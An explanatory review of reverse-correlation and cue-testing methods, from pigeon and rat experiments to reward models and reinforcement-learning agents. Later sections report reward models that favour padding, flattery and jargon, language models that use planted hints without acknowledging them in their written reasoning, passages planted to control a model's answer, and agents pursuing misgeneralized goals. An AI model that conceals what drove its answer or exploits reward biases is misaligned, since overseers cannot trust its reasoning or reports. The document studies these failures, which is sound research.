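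For other observers, the map can miss much of what they rely on. Suppose an observer answers "X" whenever two neighbouring points differ in brightness, no matter which is brighter. The noise makes the first point brighter on half of the "X" trials and the second brighter on the other half. These differences cancel in the average, so the map is blank at both points even though they determine every answer.

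Murray and Gold also worked out what Bubbles would find in a linear observer with no bias towards either answer. The expected map is

B = u + v × blur[T × (I_X − I_Y)],

where u and v are constants, I_X − I_Y is the difference between the two pictures at each point, and the blur depends on the size of the openings. A point therefore stands out only if the observer uses it and the two pictures differ there. Suppose a network leans towards "pneumonia" whenever the corner of a scan is bright, and the corner is equally bright in the two test scans. The classification image will include the corner, but the Bubbles map will not, because seeing the corner doesn't help the network to choose correctly. An experimenter looking for shortcuts usually wants to know about both kinds of influence.

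### Do masks change the strategy?

The pigeon in the worked example never uses quarter B when it can see the whole picture, because A is then visible and the bird prefers it. B still gets a value of 0.850, well above average, since the masks often hide A. Someone reading the map could easily conclude that the bird normally uses both quarters.

Murray and Gold demonstrated this problem with Kanizsa squares. A Kanizsa square consists of four notched discs, arranged so that people see the edges of a square in the empty space between them. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look "fat" or "thin". In a control version, all the notches face the same way and no square appears. Earlier experiments with added noise had shown that people judged the illusory square by one or two of its vertical sides, including the empty stretches between discs. They judged the control version by a single disc.

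Three students then did the same tasks with Bubbles masks. In the control version, all three used two or three discs, apparently relying on whichever one was visible. One student used a single disc even for the illusory square, which nobody had done in the noise experiments. The masks also made it impossible to detect whether the students used empty space, since an opening over a blank area reveals nothing.

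Gosselin and Schyns had checked for such effects in their original face experiment by showing people only the regions they had identified with Bubbles. Accuracy was about as high as with whole faces. Murray and Gold replied that the result would be the same if a face had several features that were each enough for the task and people normally used just one or two. The check was also too easy to pass, because Gosselin and Schyns had set both kinds of picture to the same total contrast, which gave the useful regions higher contrast when they appeared alone.

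The dispute continued in the same journal. In *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, Murray and Gold (2004) summarised and answered the main points of Gosselin and Schyns's defence. Gosselin and Schyns argued that the linear observer is too simple to set standards for research on recognition. They also argued that Bubbles could recover the template if experimenters used single-pixel openings and divided the map by I_X − I_Y. Murray and Gold objected that this division is impossible where the pictures are identical and greatly magnifies random error where they are nearly so. People do use such places, for instance when they judge whether two lines are aligned and use a line that never moves as a landmark.

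On whether Bubbles changes people's strategy, Gosselin and Schyns pointed out that objects in everyday life often hide parts of one another, so people are used to incomplete views. They also ran a new face experiment in which Bubbles and added noise gave roughly similar maps. In another experiment, the contrast people needed fell steadily as the number of openings rose, which suggested that their strategy had stayed the same. Murray and Gold answered that people rarely identify a face through 25 small openings. They thought the noise map in the first experiment had been calculated wrongly, and noted that the second used 400 to 700 tiny openings, whereas earlier experiments used about 25 larger ones. With that many openings, some part of every feature is nearly always visible, so people have less reason to change strategy.

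Murray and Gold have the stronger argument about strategy, because one clear case is enough to show that masks can change it. That case doesn't show that masks changed the strategy of Gibson's pigeons or of the monkey that used the background. An experimenter can check the map by covering one feature at a time in otherwise whole pictures. In the worked example, covering A alone would lower the pigeon's accuracy from 90% to 80%, and covering B alone would have no effect. Murray and Gold also suggested a mask that hides nothing and instead raises or lowers the contrast of every point by around 10%. They expected it to produce the same map as ordinary Bubbles for a linear observer, with less risk of changing the observer's strategy.

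Murray and Gold's preference for added noise is harder to apply to neural networks because it rests on a proof about linear observers. They acknowledged that nobody had worked out what Bubbles measures in nonlinear observers. Deep networks are strongly nonlinear, so neither method is guaranteed to identify the features they rely on.

### Reducing the number of trials

In random sampling, most trials test alterations that don't matter. Rosselli and colleagues used between 10 and 90 openings per mask and collected at least 3,000 masked trials for each view of each object. The masks lowered the rats' accuracy from roughly 65–75% to 55–60%, which left little room for any one region to make a difference. If a rat gets about 57% right and a region is visible in half of 3,000 trials, seeing the region must raise accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points for the experimenter to distinguish the effect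 from chance. Detecting an effect half that size would take 12,000 trials.

*Novel Tailored Noise Accelerates Reverse Correlation Experiments* (Duwell and Greenberg, 2026) reports that experiments with added noise also often need 5,000 to 10,000 trials. Reverse correlation is the general name for working back from responses to the random variations that went with them. Duwell and Greenberg gave their noise the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the pictures in the task. The maps made from people's responses became readable with fewer than 1,000 trials, while ordinary white noise produced no readable map after 3,750. However, noise that resembles the pictures is less likely to reveal a cue at an unexpected level of detail.

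Another way to save trials is to let the subject's responses determine what it sees next. In *Visualizing search behavior with adaptive discriminations*, Cook and Qadri (2014) did this with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. A pigeon had to find and peck a medium-grey item among one to nine lighter or darker ones. Six "genes" controlled each display: the number of other items, the size, shape and spacing of the items, and the brightness of the target and of the rest. Whenever the bird succeeded, the program made four copies of the display's genes, changed each slightly and added them to a pool. In each session, it drew 20 displays from this pool and generated 40 at random.

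After almost 12,000 trials over three months, the size and number of items turned out to matter most. In trials where the bird chose an item, it found the target in 92% of the displays from the pool and 84% of the random ones. It made no choice in about a third of all trials, and the program treated these as failures. The program may therefore have selected displays that the bird was willing to attempt as well as displays it found easy. In earlier experiments, Cook and Qadri restarted the process from different sets of displays, and it ended with much the same kind of display each time. All these results come from a single pigeon.

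Cook and Qadri's program searched for displays on which the bird would succeed. Bond and Kamil had earlier selected for failure, using blue jays that hunted digital moths on a screen. Moths that the jays found left no descendants, so the surviving moths became harder and harder to see. Someone testing a trained model would often prefer this version, because it collects cases where the model fails. Both versions can explore only the properties that the experimenter has encoded as genes.

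### Noise and random faces for networks

A network can complete more trials in minutes than an animal could in a lifetime. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) showed a million images of pure noise to a small convolutional network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They then averaged the images that the network labelled as each digit. A person could easily recognise the averages for 0 to 7. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, a bias that a test on real digits would not have revealed.

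Borji and Lin tested how much the averages had captured by using them as templates, giving each real digit the label of the template it matched best. This classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. So the averages contain information about the network, but they reproduce only a small part of what it can do.

They also tested logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixels and so comes close to a linear observer. Its noise maps did not look like digits, yet they classified 47.6% of the digits correctly, much better than the recognisable maps from the network. How much sense a map makes to a person is therefore a poor guide to how well it describes the classifier. The regression's actual weights classified 83.8% correctly, so a million trials recovered only part of even a simple template.

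The method almost failed on networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. With a million noise images that contained faint, picture-like structure, the best accuracy was 0.18%, or 90 correct photographs out of 50,000, where guessing would get about 50. That network, ResNet-152, never assigned 564 of its 1,000 labels to any noise image, so those categories had no map. Borji and Lin used noise images much smaller than the training photographs, and they expected better results with more samples. The nature of the task probably matters too. Unlike a handwritten 3, whose curves are always in about the same place, a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size and in many colours, so no single average can represent what the network responds to.

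One solution is to randomise something more meaningful than pixels. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used a computer model of faces to vary three-dimensional shape and skin texture. Fourteen people looked at sets of six random faces, chose the one most like a colleague they knew, and rated the resemblance. The researchers then calculated which features went with high ratings and used them to reconstruct how each person remembered the colleague's face.

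The researchers did the same for five networks they had trained on about three million generated faces. The networks did not rate faces, so they fitted a formula that predicted each person's ratings from the activity in one layer of the network. The comparison was therefore not purely behavioural, although the reconstruction used only the predicted ratings.

The best predictions came from a network that had learned to redraw any face as seen from the front. A much simpler model, which summarised the pixels without a deep network, predicted almost as well. But the faces that Daube and colleagues reconstructed from the network's predictions were closer to the faces people remembered, and the simple model did much worse when the faces turned to the side.

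*Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* compares the Bubbles maps from Alemi-Neissi's rats with maps calculated from the layers of VGG, an image-recognition network. The rats relied on the tips of an object's lobes. The network's early layers gave blurry maps that varied from view to view, and its later layers mostly picked out the edges of the lobes. None of the layers' maps closely resembled the rats' maps, but the ideal observer's did.

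### Random deletion as an explanation

Machine-learning researchers have developed methods very close to Bubbles, usually to explain a network's answer to a single input. Unlike maps based on a network's gradients, these methods need only its outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered a photograph with thousands of random masks and recorded the probability p that the network gave to a chosen label, such as "sheep". The importance of each point is

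(sum of p × mask over all trials) / (number of trials × average openness of the masks).

RISE uses the Bubbles formula but replaces "correct" or "incorrect" with a probability, and the actual sum of the masks with the expected sum. Using probabilities means it needs fewer trials, because a fall in probability is informative even when the network's answer stays the same. RISE also explains any label the researcher chooses, so it can show what led a network to a wrong answer.

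LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), divides a photograph into irregular segments and hides random sets of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which segments were visible, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The formula only has to hold near one photograph, which is a much weaker assumption than assuming a linear observer.

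Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a shortcut they had planted. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They then showed 27 students who knew some machine learning ten of its predictions, including one that mislabelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Twelve of the students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and ten trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's maps, which highlighted the snow, 25 mentioned it and three trusted the classifier. The maps showed only where the cue was, so a person still had to recognise it as snow.

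*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the same logic to text, to find which sentences of a document a language model used for its answer. The researchers deleted random sets of sentences, measured how probable the original answer remained, and fitted a linear formula with one weight per sentence. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one statement in the answer depends on only a few sentences, so 32 random deletions were often enough. The researchers also used the weights to find passages that an attacker had planted in a document to control the model's answer. A developer could use the same procedure to test whether a model that grades essays is responding to the argument or to a flattering sentence at the end.

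### Location, combinations and filling the gaps

A map of important regions shows where a cue is but not what it is. Zoccolan makes this point about the rats that used the tips of the lobes. They might have recognised the direction each lobe pointed or only looked for bright patches in a certain arrangement, and both strategies would give the same map. To decide between them, an experimenter would have to turn the tips without moving them, which is a test of a named cue. Daube and colleagues partly avoided the problem by varying shape and texture separately, but they could do this only because they had a model that generated faces from those properties.

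Maps that score each region separately can also hide how regions work together. Suppose three subjects score 50% by guessing when regions A and B are both hidden, and 90% when both are visible. They differ only when exactly one region is visible. If each region is visible on half of the trials, the results are as follows.

| Subject | Accuracy with only one region visible | Overall accuracy | Bubbles value for A and for B |
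|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both regions | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Adds up evidence from both | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Needs either region | 90% | 80% | 90% |

In every case, A and B are each 10 percentage points above the subject's overall accuracy, so maps drawn relative to the average would look identical. The experimenter can distinguish the subjects by sorting the trials by whether A, B, both or neither was visible. But even for one pair chosen in advance, detecting this kind of interaction takes four times as many trials as detecting an equally large effect of a single region. With 100 regions, there are 4,950 pairs to check. If each region is visible in a tenth of trials, a given pair appears together in 1% of them, or about 30 times in 3,000.

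Networks can run the extra trials, but researchers have also found ways to reduce the number needed. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few combinations of input pieces matter, and chooses which pieces to delete so that those combinations can be calculated from the results. The method was applied to language models with inputs of up to about 1,000 pieces, whereas earlier methods for finding interactions could handle about 20. On long inputs, the combinations predicted the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than scores for separate pieces did. If a model's answer depended on many combinations, the assumption would fail and the method would no longer reduce the number of trials.

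Finally, whatever replaces the hidden part of an input can itself act as a cue. If a researcher filled the hidden segments of a wolf photograph with white, the classifier might treat the white areas as snow, and hiding the real snow would appear to make no difference. Black patches or abrupt gaps in a text can also push a network towards particular answers. Researchers can reduce this risk by repeating the analysis with several fillings, such as grey, blur and pieces of other photographs, and trusting only the regions that stand out with all of them.

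## Changing one feature in steps

To find out how a response changes as a cue gets stronger or weaker, an experimenter presents the cue at a series of values, keeps everything else the same and records the response to each value. Random masks can suggest a cue, and removing that cue entirely shows whether responses depend on it, but neither test shows how responses vary with the cue's strength.

### Generalisation gradients

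In 1956, the psychologists Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish tested how pigeons respond to colour as its wavelength changes. They rewarded pigeons for pecking a disc lit with one wavelength, such as 550 nanometres (green), then stopped the food and showed the birds a range of wavelengths. The pigeons pecked most at or near the trained wavelength, and less as the light got further from it in either direction. A graph of responses against the value of the cue is called a generalisation gradient.

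The slope of the gradient between two values of the cue, x₁ and x₂, is

slope = (response at x₂ − response at x₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

If a pigeon pecks 300 times at 550 nanometres and 150 times at 570, its responses fall by 7.5 pecks per nanometre. If it instead pecks 300 times at both wavelengths, the slope is zero and wavelength does not control its pecking in that range. A steeper slope means that the animal discriminates more between the stimuli (*Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs*).

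A flat gradient could mean that the animal ignores the cue or that it cannot perceive the differences. *Searching for nothing* describes an experiment by Jenkins and Harrison that separated these explanations. They gave one group of pigeons food for pecking during a 1,000-hertz tone and no food in silence. These birds later pecked fastest at pitches near 1,000 hertz. They trained a second group with the tone always on, so it carried no information about food, and those birds pecked at much the same rate at every pitch. The first group showed that pigeons can hear the differences, so the second group must have been ignoring them.

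### Responses beyond the trained value

The strongest response can come at a value other than the trained one. In the 1950s, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of 550 nanometres and gave them nothing at 560. Livesey and McLaren (2017) report in *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* that the birds then responded more to 540 nanometres, which they had never been rewarded for, than to 550. Psychologists call this peak shift.

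Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937. Reward creates a tendency to respond that spreads to similar stimuli, non-reward creates a tendency to hold back that also spreads, and the animal responds according to the difference. With bell-shaped curves and illustrative numbers, the difference at wavelength x is

e^(−(x − 550)²/450) − 0.6 × e^(−(x − 560)²/450).

| Wavelength | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
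|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 540 nm | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 560 nm (not rewarded) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Moving from 550 to 540 weakens the tendency to respond, but it weakens the tendency to hold back even more. Further below 540, both tendencies fade, and so does the response.

On some dimensions, the response doesn't fade as the stimulus changes. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments on insects, fish, birds, mammals and other animals and found two main shapes of gradient. When a change only rearranges the stimulation, as a change of wavelength does, the gradient peaks close to the familiar value. When a change makes the stimulation more intense, the response often keeps rising, and some new stimuli produce a much stronger response than familiar ones. *Asymmetrical Generalization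 of Length in the Rat* similarly reports that rats that had learned to approach a panel of a certain length spent more time near a panel twice as long than near the original.

*Is Generalization General?* explains that psychologists usually take a peaked gradient as a sign that the subject has learned to respond to similarity, and a steadily rising one as a sign that it has learned a rule such as "the greener one goes left". People often produce rising gradients in two-choice tasks where pigeons show peak shift. But the rats' gradient also rose with length, and few psychologists would say that rats learned a verbal rule. A rising gradient is therefore weak evidence that the subject follows a rule, but it is a good guide to how the subject will respond to more extreme values.

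### Psychometric functions

When a subject chooses between two responses, the experimenter can plot how often it makes one of them at each value of the cue. The resulting curve, usually S-shaped, is a psychometric function. Tafazoli, Di Filippo and Zoccolan (2012), in *Transformation-Tolerant Object Recognition in Rats Revealed by Visual Priming*, drew theirs with the formula

F(x) = a + b × [erf((x − m)/s) + 1] / 2,

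where erf is a standard S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The curve climbs from a to a + b and is halfway up at x = m, the threshold. A small s makes it steep. With a = 0, b = 1, m = 50 and s = 20, the subject makes the response 50% of the time when x is 50, 76% when x is 60 and 92% when x is 70.

These rats sorted blends of two objects after seeing a flash of one of the objects. Here x was the percentage of one object in the blend, and F(x) was how often the rats reported that object. After each flash, the screen went blank for 66 milliseconds, then the blend appeared for 800. Rats earned juice for classifying the blend correctly but got no feedback about the flashed object. If a rat responded before the blend appeared, the trial ended.

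The flash moved the whole psychometric function up or down, depending on which object it showed. Tafazoli and colleagues used the average vertical distance between the curves with and without the flash to measure how similar a new view of an object looked to the familiar one. They tried 16 new views over four months. The new view shifted the curve significantly in 112 of 154 tests on individual rats, compared with about eight expected by chance. Larger rotations produced smaller shifts. Views that combined a change of size with a change of position or a tilt had the weakest effects, and some of these were not significant.

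The rats were also slower to respond when the flashed object and the blend called for opposite responses. Views that caused longer delays also tended to shift the curve more (a correlation of 0.8). A flash of random noise, or of an evenly mixed blend, gave nearly the same baseline as no flash, so distraction cannot explain the shifts. However, these results come from five of the original 12 rats. The researchers chose these five partly because the familiar views of both objects shifted their curves, so the average shift is probably larger than in rats generally.

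An experimenter also has to choose the right range of values. Green, Hu and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Relate External Sensory Features*, asked people whether striped patches tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. They measured sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here the hit rate is how often people answered "clockwise" when the tilt was clockwise, and the false-alarm rate is how often they gave that answer when it was not. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations. Rates of 84% and 16% give a d′ of about 2. A preference for answering "clockwise" raises both rates, so it largely cancels out.

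Sensitivity rose in proportion to the tilt between 0.4 and 2.4 degrees. In a second experiment, with faint patches in visual noise and tilts of 7 to 42 degrees, sensitivity rose at first and then levelled off. Small networks trained on the same task showed both patterns. Someone who tested only the largest tilts would have found an almost flat gradient and might have concluded that people and networks ignored tilt, even though tilt determined the correct answer on every trial.

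### Editing one attribute of a text

To apply the design to a language model, an experimenter chooses a measurable attribute, such as the number of words or paragraphs. The experimenter then writes several versions of the same prompt or answer that differ only in that attribute, and records the model's response to each. Averaging the results over many prompts gives the gradient.

Reward models suit this design well because their output is already a number. A reward model is a network that scores answers while developers train a language model, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of answers from which people have picked the better one. If the scores of two answers are r₁ and r₂, the reward model gives the first a probability of

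1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

of being the preferred one.

An experimenter could test for a preference for length by padding a correct 50-word answer with restatements of its points. The experimenter could also pad a copy that contains a factual error. The scores in this table are invented.

| Words | Score without the error | Probability of being preferred to the 50-word correct answer | Score with the error |
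|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 60% | 0.8 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 69% | 1.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 73% | 1.4 |

Each of the first two doublings in length raises the score by 0.4, and the error lowers it by 0.6, so a wrong answer of 200 words scores higher than a correct one of 50 words. This preference for padding is a misaligned feature, one that steers a model towards something its designers did not want. The gradient also keeps rising, like the rats' gradient for panels, so training a language model with these scores could push it to write longer answers than any in the table.

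Comparing existing answers of different lengths is easier but less informative. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) plots the average score that reward models gave to mathematical answers of different lengths. The graph looks like a generalisation gradient, but each point represents different answers, so the longer ones may have scored higher because their reasoning was better.

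A flat average gradient can hide a model's reliance on a feature. For example, a reward model might favour long essays but short replies to yes-or-no questions, and these preferences could cancel out in the average. The experimenter should plot separate gradients for different kinds of prompt.

### Unwanted preferences in reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of this kind in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. For each of five attributes (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), they made pairs of answers to 100 questions, in which one answer had more of the attribute. They tested four reward models and three general language models acting as judges, and asked three people to choose between the answers in each pair.

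The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. These rates alone don't show which bias is more serious, because people may share the preference. People usually liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half, which is worse than chance. The average disagreement over all five attributes was 39.4%. Some of this may come from inconsistency in the human judgments, since a majority of three people can easily change when the answers are close in quality.

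The general language models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did. A developer who replaced human judges with a general language model could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that those judges did not have.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the preferences to the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had picked that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had picked that one 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have strengthened these modest tendencies. On the edited pairs, having more of an attribute correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

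These percentages show how often a model preferred the edited answer, but not by how much. A reward model that scored every wordy answer 0.01 points above its shorter version would prefer the wordy one 100% of the time, though a single factual error might easily outweigh that difference. Two versions per question also can't show whether the preference keeps growing as answers get wordier. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that length can matter more at some lengths than at others. Its method for correcting length bias changed one reward model's scores by less than 10% for shorter answers but by up to 20% for long ones.

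Other researchers use unedited pairs of answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, though the longer one is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. This conflict test between length and quality measures how often a reward model gets such pairs wrong. It cannot show how many of the errors are due to length, because the answers also differ in content.

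### When an edit changes something else

Editing an answer to change one feature can also change its content. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer reads "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The wordy version also mentions jogging, cycling and the stress hormone cortisol, and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. A reward model that preferred the wordy version might be responding to the extra information or the technical vocabulary, and some readers would reasonably prefer it too.

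Researchers usually have a language model write the edits, but it tends to make other changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. To address this, they rewrite the answer twice, reversing the change the second time, and compare the two rewrites.

Imagine a reward model that adds 0.5 points for positive sentiment and 0.3 points for the absence of typing errors.

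| Version of a film review | Sentiment | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 1.3 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives an effect of 0.8, which includes the effect of correcting errors. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.5, the true effect of sentiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this procedure for their pairs.

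Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the change, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the attribute. Changes to typing errors probably meet the first assumption, but the side effects of changing length often won't. A language model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and remove them when asked to shorten it again. The two rewrites would then differ in information as well as length, and comparing their scores would not separate the two effects. An experimenter could check for this by counting the facts in each version and discarding pairs whose counts differ.

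Reber and colleagues also point out that adding an attribute can have a different effect from removing it. Making an unhelpful answer helpful might raise its score by more than the reverse change lowers it. To find out whether a language model could raise its score by adding flattery, a developer should therefore add flattery to plain answers.

### Hints and what the model reports

In a related experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's answer changes to match it. They measure the hint's influence by how far it shifts responses to something else, much as with the flashed object in the experiment on rats. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the hint's influence with that reasoning.

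*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then pick one of the other options at random and add a sentence before the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option and use another language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Searching for keywords would be less reliable, because a model can mention a hint without using it.

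Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models may have different rates.

Some switches are not caused by the hint, since a model may answer the same question differently on another run. If 3% of answers would have changed to the hinted option anyway and 20% change to it when the hint is present, then about 15% of the switches are accidental, and reasoning that leaves out the hint may be accurate in those cases. Running each question several times without the hint shows how often answers change to the hinted option by chance.

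*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a different objection, that written reasoning can be faithful even when it never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to give more weight to one fact about the question, and the model might then accurately describe how that fact led to its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) offers a way to investigate such cases, which is to rerun the model from different points in its written reasoning and record how the distribution of final answers changes. This can show whether the hint's influence enters at one step or builds up over many sentences.

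The objection matters for deciding whether the model's reasoning is misleading, but much less for finding out which cues it relies on. Someone who reads only the reasoning will miss the hint in either case. If a model acknowledges a hint in 25% of the cases where it relies on it and never otherwise, an observer who begins with a 50% suspicion of reliance should lower it only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

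after reading reasoning that leaves out the hint. An acknowledgement would be much stronger evidence, provided that models rarely claim to use hints they have ignored.

People can also respond to differences they can't describe, so their choices can reveal features that their descriptions would miss. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found that people trained to tell similar stimuli apart showed peak shift at first, as pigeons do, and later switched to a steadily rising gradient. The early peak shift was related to people's inability to say how the training stimuli differed.

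Hints can also vary in strength. An experimenter could attribute the suggested answer to a classmate, a teacher or a professor, and plot how often the model follows it, separately for easy and hard questions. It would be sensible for the model to follow the professor only when it was uncertain, but if it switched from answers it otherwise always got right, it would be relying on authority too much. A single average for all questions could hide this difference.

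### Measuring the strength of a known feature

Varying a feature in steps works best when the experimenter already suspects that the model relies on it and wants to measure its effect. Because a reward model scores every response on one scale, the experimenter can express the effect of flattery or length as the number of factual errors it would offset. This is more useful to a developer than knowing only that the reward model has a bias, because it indicates which preference is most likely to lead to wrong answers.

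The same measurements can show whether a correction has worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted attribute was marked as worse. This cut the average gap between how often models and people chose the edited version by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but average disagreement with people about individual pairs fell much less, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

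Removing a preference completely can also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and score but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. It also warns that correcting one bias can redirect a language model's training towards others, and that correcting for length is most likely to affect flattery and expressed confidence. A developer who flattens the gradient for length should therefore remeasure the gradients for flattery and confidence, using the same edited answers.

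## Tests of what a trained agent is pursuing

Removing a cue or varying it in steps shows what triggers a response, but not what outcome the response is aimed at. A rat that presses a lever whenever a light comes on is using the light as a cue. It may be pressing because it expects food, or because pressing has become automatic. As long as the lever delivers food the rat likes, the two cases look the same.

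Which outcome a system pursues matters most for agents, which take a series of actions and respond to the results. A classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels some inputs, but an agent pursuing the wrong outcome can use all its skills to reach it in situations its trainers never tested. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal there. They consider this more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents.

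### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists can find out whether an action is aimed at an outcome by changing how much the outcome is worth. This is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used it on rats in 1981:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, some of the rats ate that food and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The comparison rats also became ill, but not after eating the food they had pressed for.
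3. All the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

The rats that had learned to dislike the food pressed the lever less than the comparison rats did. Illness had never followed their lever presses, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. If the experimenters had delivered food during the test, the rats could have learned to stop from the unpleasant result of each press, without using what they already knew.

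Adams found the following year that the result depended on how much the rats had practiced. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. If a rat refuses the food but still presses the lever, the food's current value is not controlling the pressing. Psychologists call such an action a habit.

Later experimenters gave each rat two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution, and let it eat its fill of one food just before the test. Healthy rats cut back mainly on the lever for that food. Rats with damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, cut back on both. If the test had used only one lever, their general loss of interest would have looked like a normal response to devaluation.

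### Place or turn

Devaluation shows whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. Another test shows whether an animal has learned a destination or a movement. Suppose a rat always starts from the north arm of a cross-shaped maze and finds food in the west arm. It can learn to go to that place, or it can learn to turn right. On a probe trial, the experimenter starts the rat from the south arm. A rat that learned the place turns left and enters the west arm, while a rat that learned the turn goes right and enters the east arm.

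In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats in such a maze for 14 days and gave them probe trials on days 8 and 16. On day 8, untreated rats went to the place where they had found food. On day 16, the same rats made their usual turn, which took them to the wrong arm. Both strategies led to the food in ordinary trials, so the rats' success rate could not have revealed the change.

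Before the probe trials, Packard and McGaugh injected some rats with an anaesthetic in the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits. Those rats went to the correct place even on day 16. They still knew where the food was, but without the anaesthetic a habit would have hidden that knowledge. A probe trial shows which strategy controls behaviour at the time, but the subject may have learned others.

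As training continues, rats often switch from heading to a place to repeating a turn, but not always. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats in water mazes started with the turn and later switched to the place. Stress and plain surroundings favour turning, and giving rats a second memory task during training can prevent the usual switch. An experimenter therefore can't predict the strategy from the amount of training alone, and has to run probes at several points in training.

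### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known version of this test for networks uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. A computer generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

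Counting coins is a poor way to measure whether an agent is pursuing them, because an agent that simply runs right will hit many by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues accounted for accidental hits by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence.

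Moving the coin did not show whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall, so the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so those values would have been a misleading guide to where the agent was going.

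Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games.

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese somewhere else | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | Yellow gem and red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

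The keys are a useful case because the agent had used them to open chests, yet it kept collecting them when it had more than it could use.

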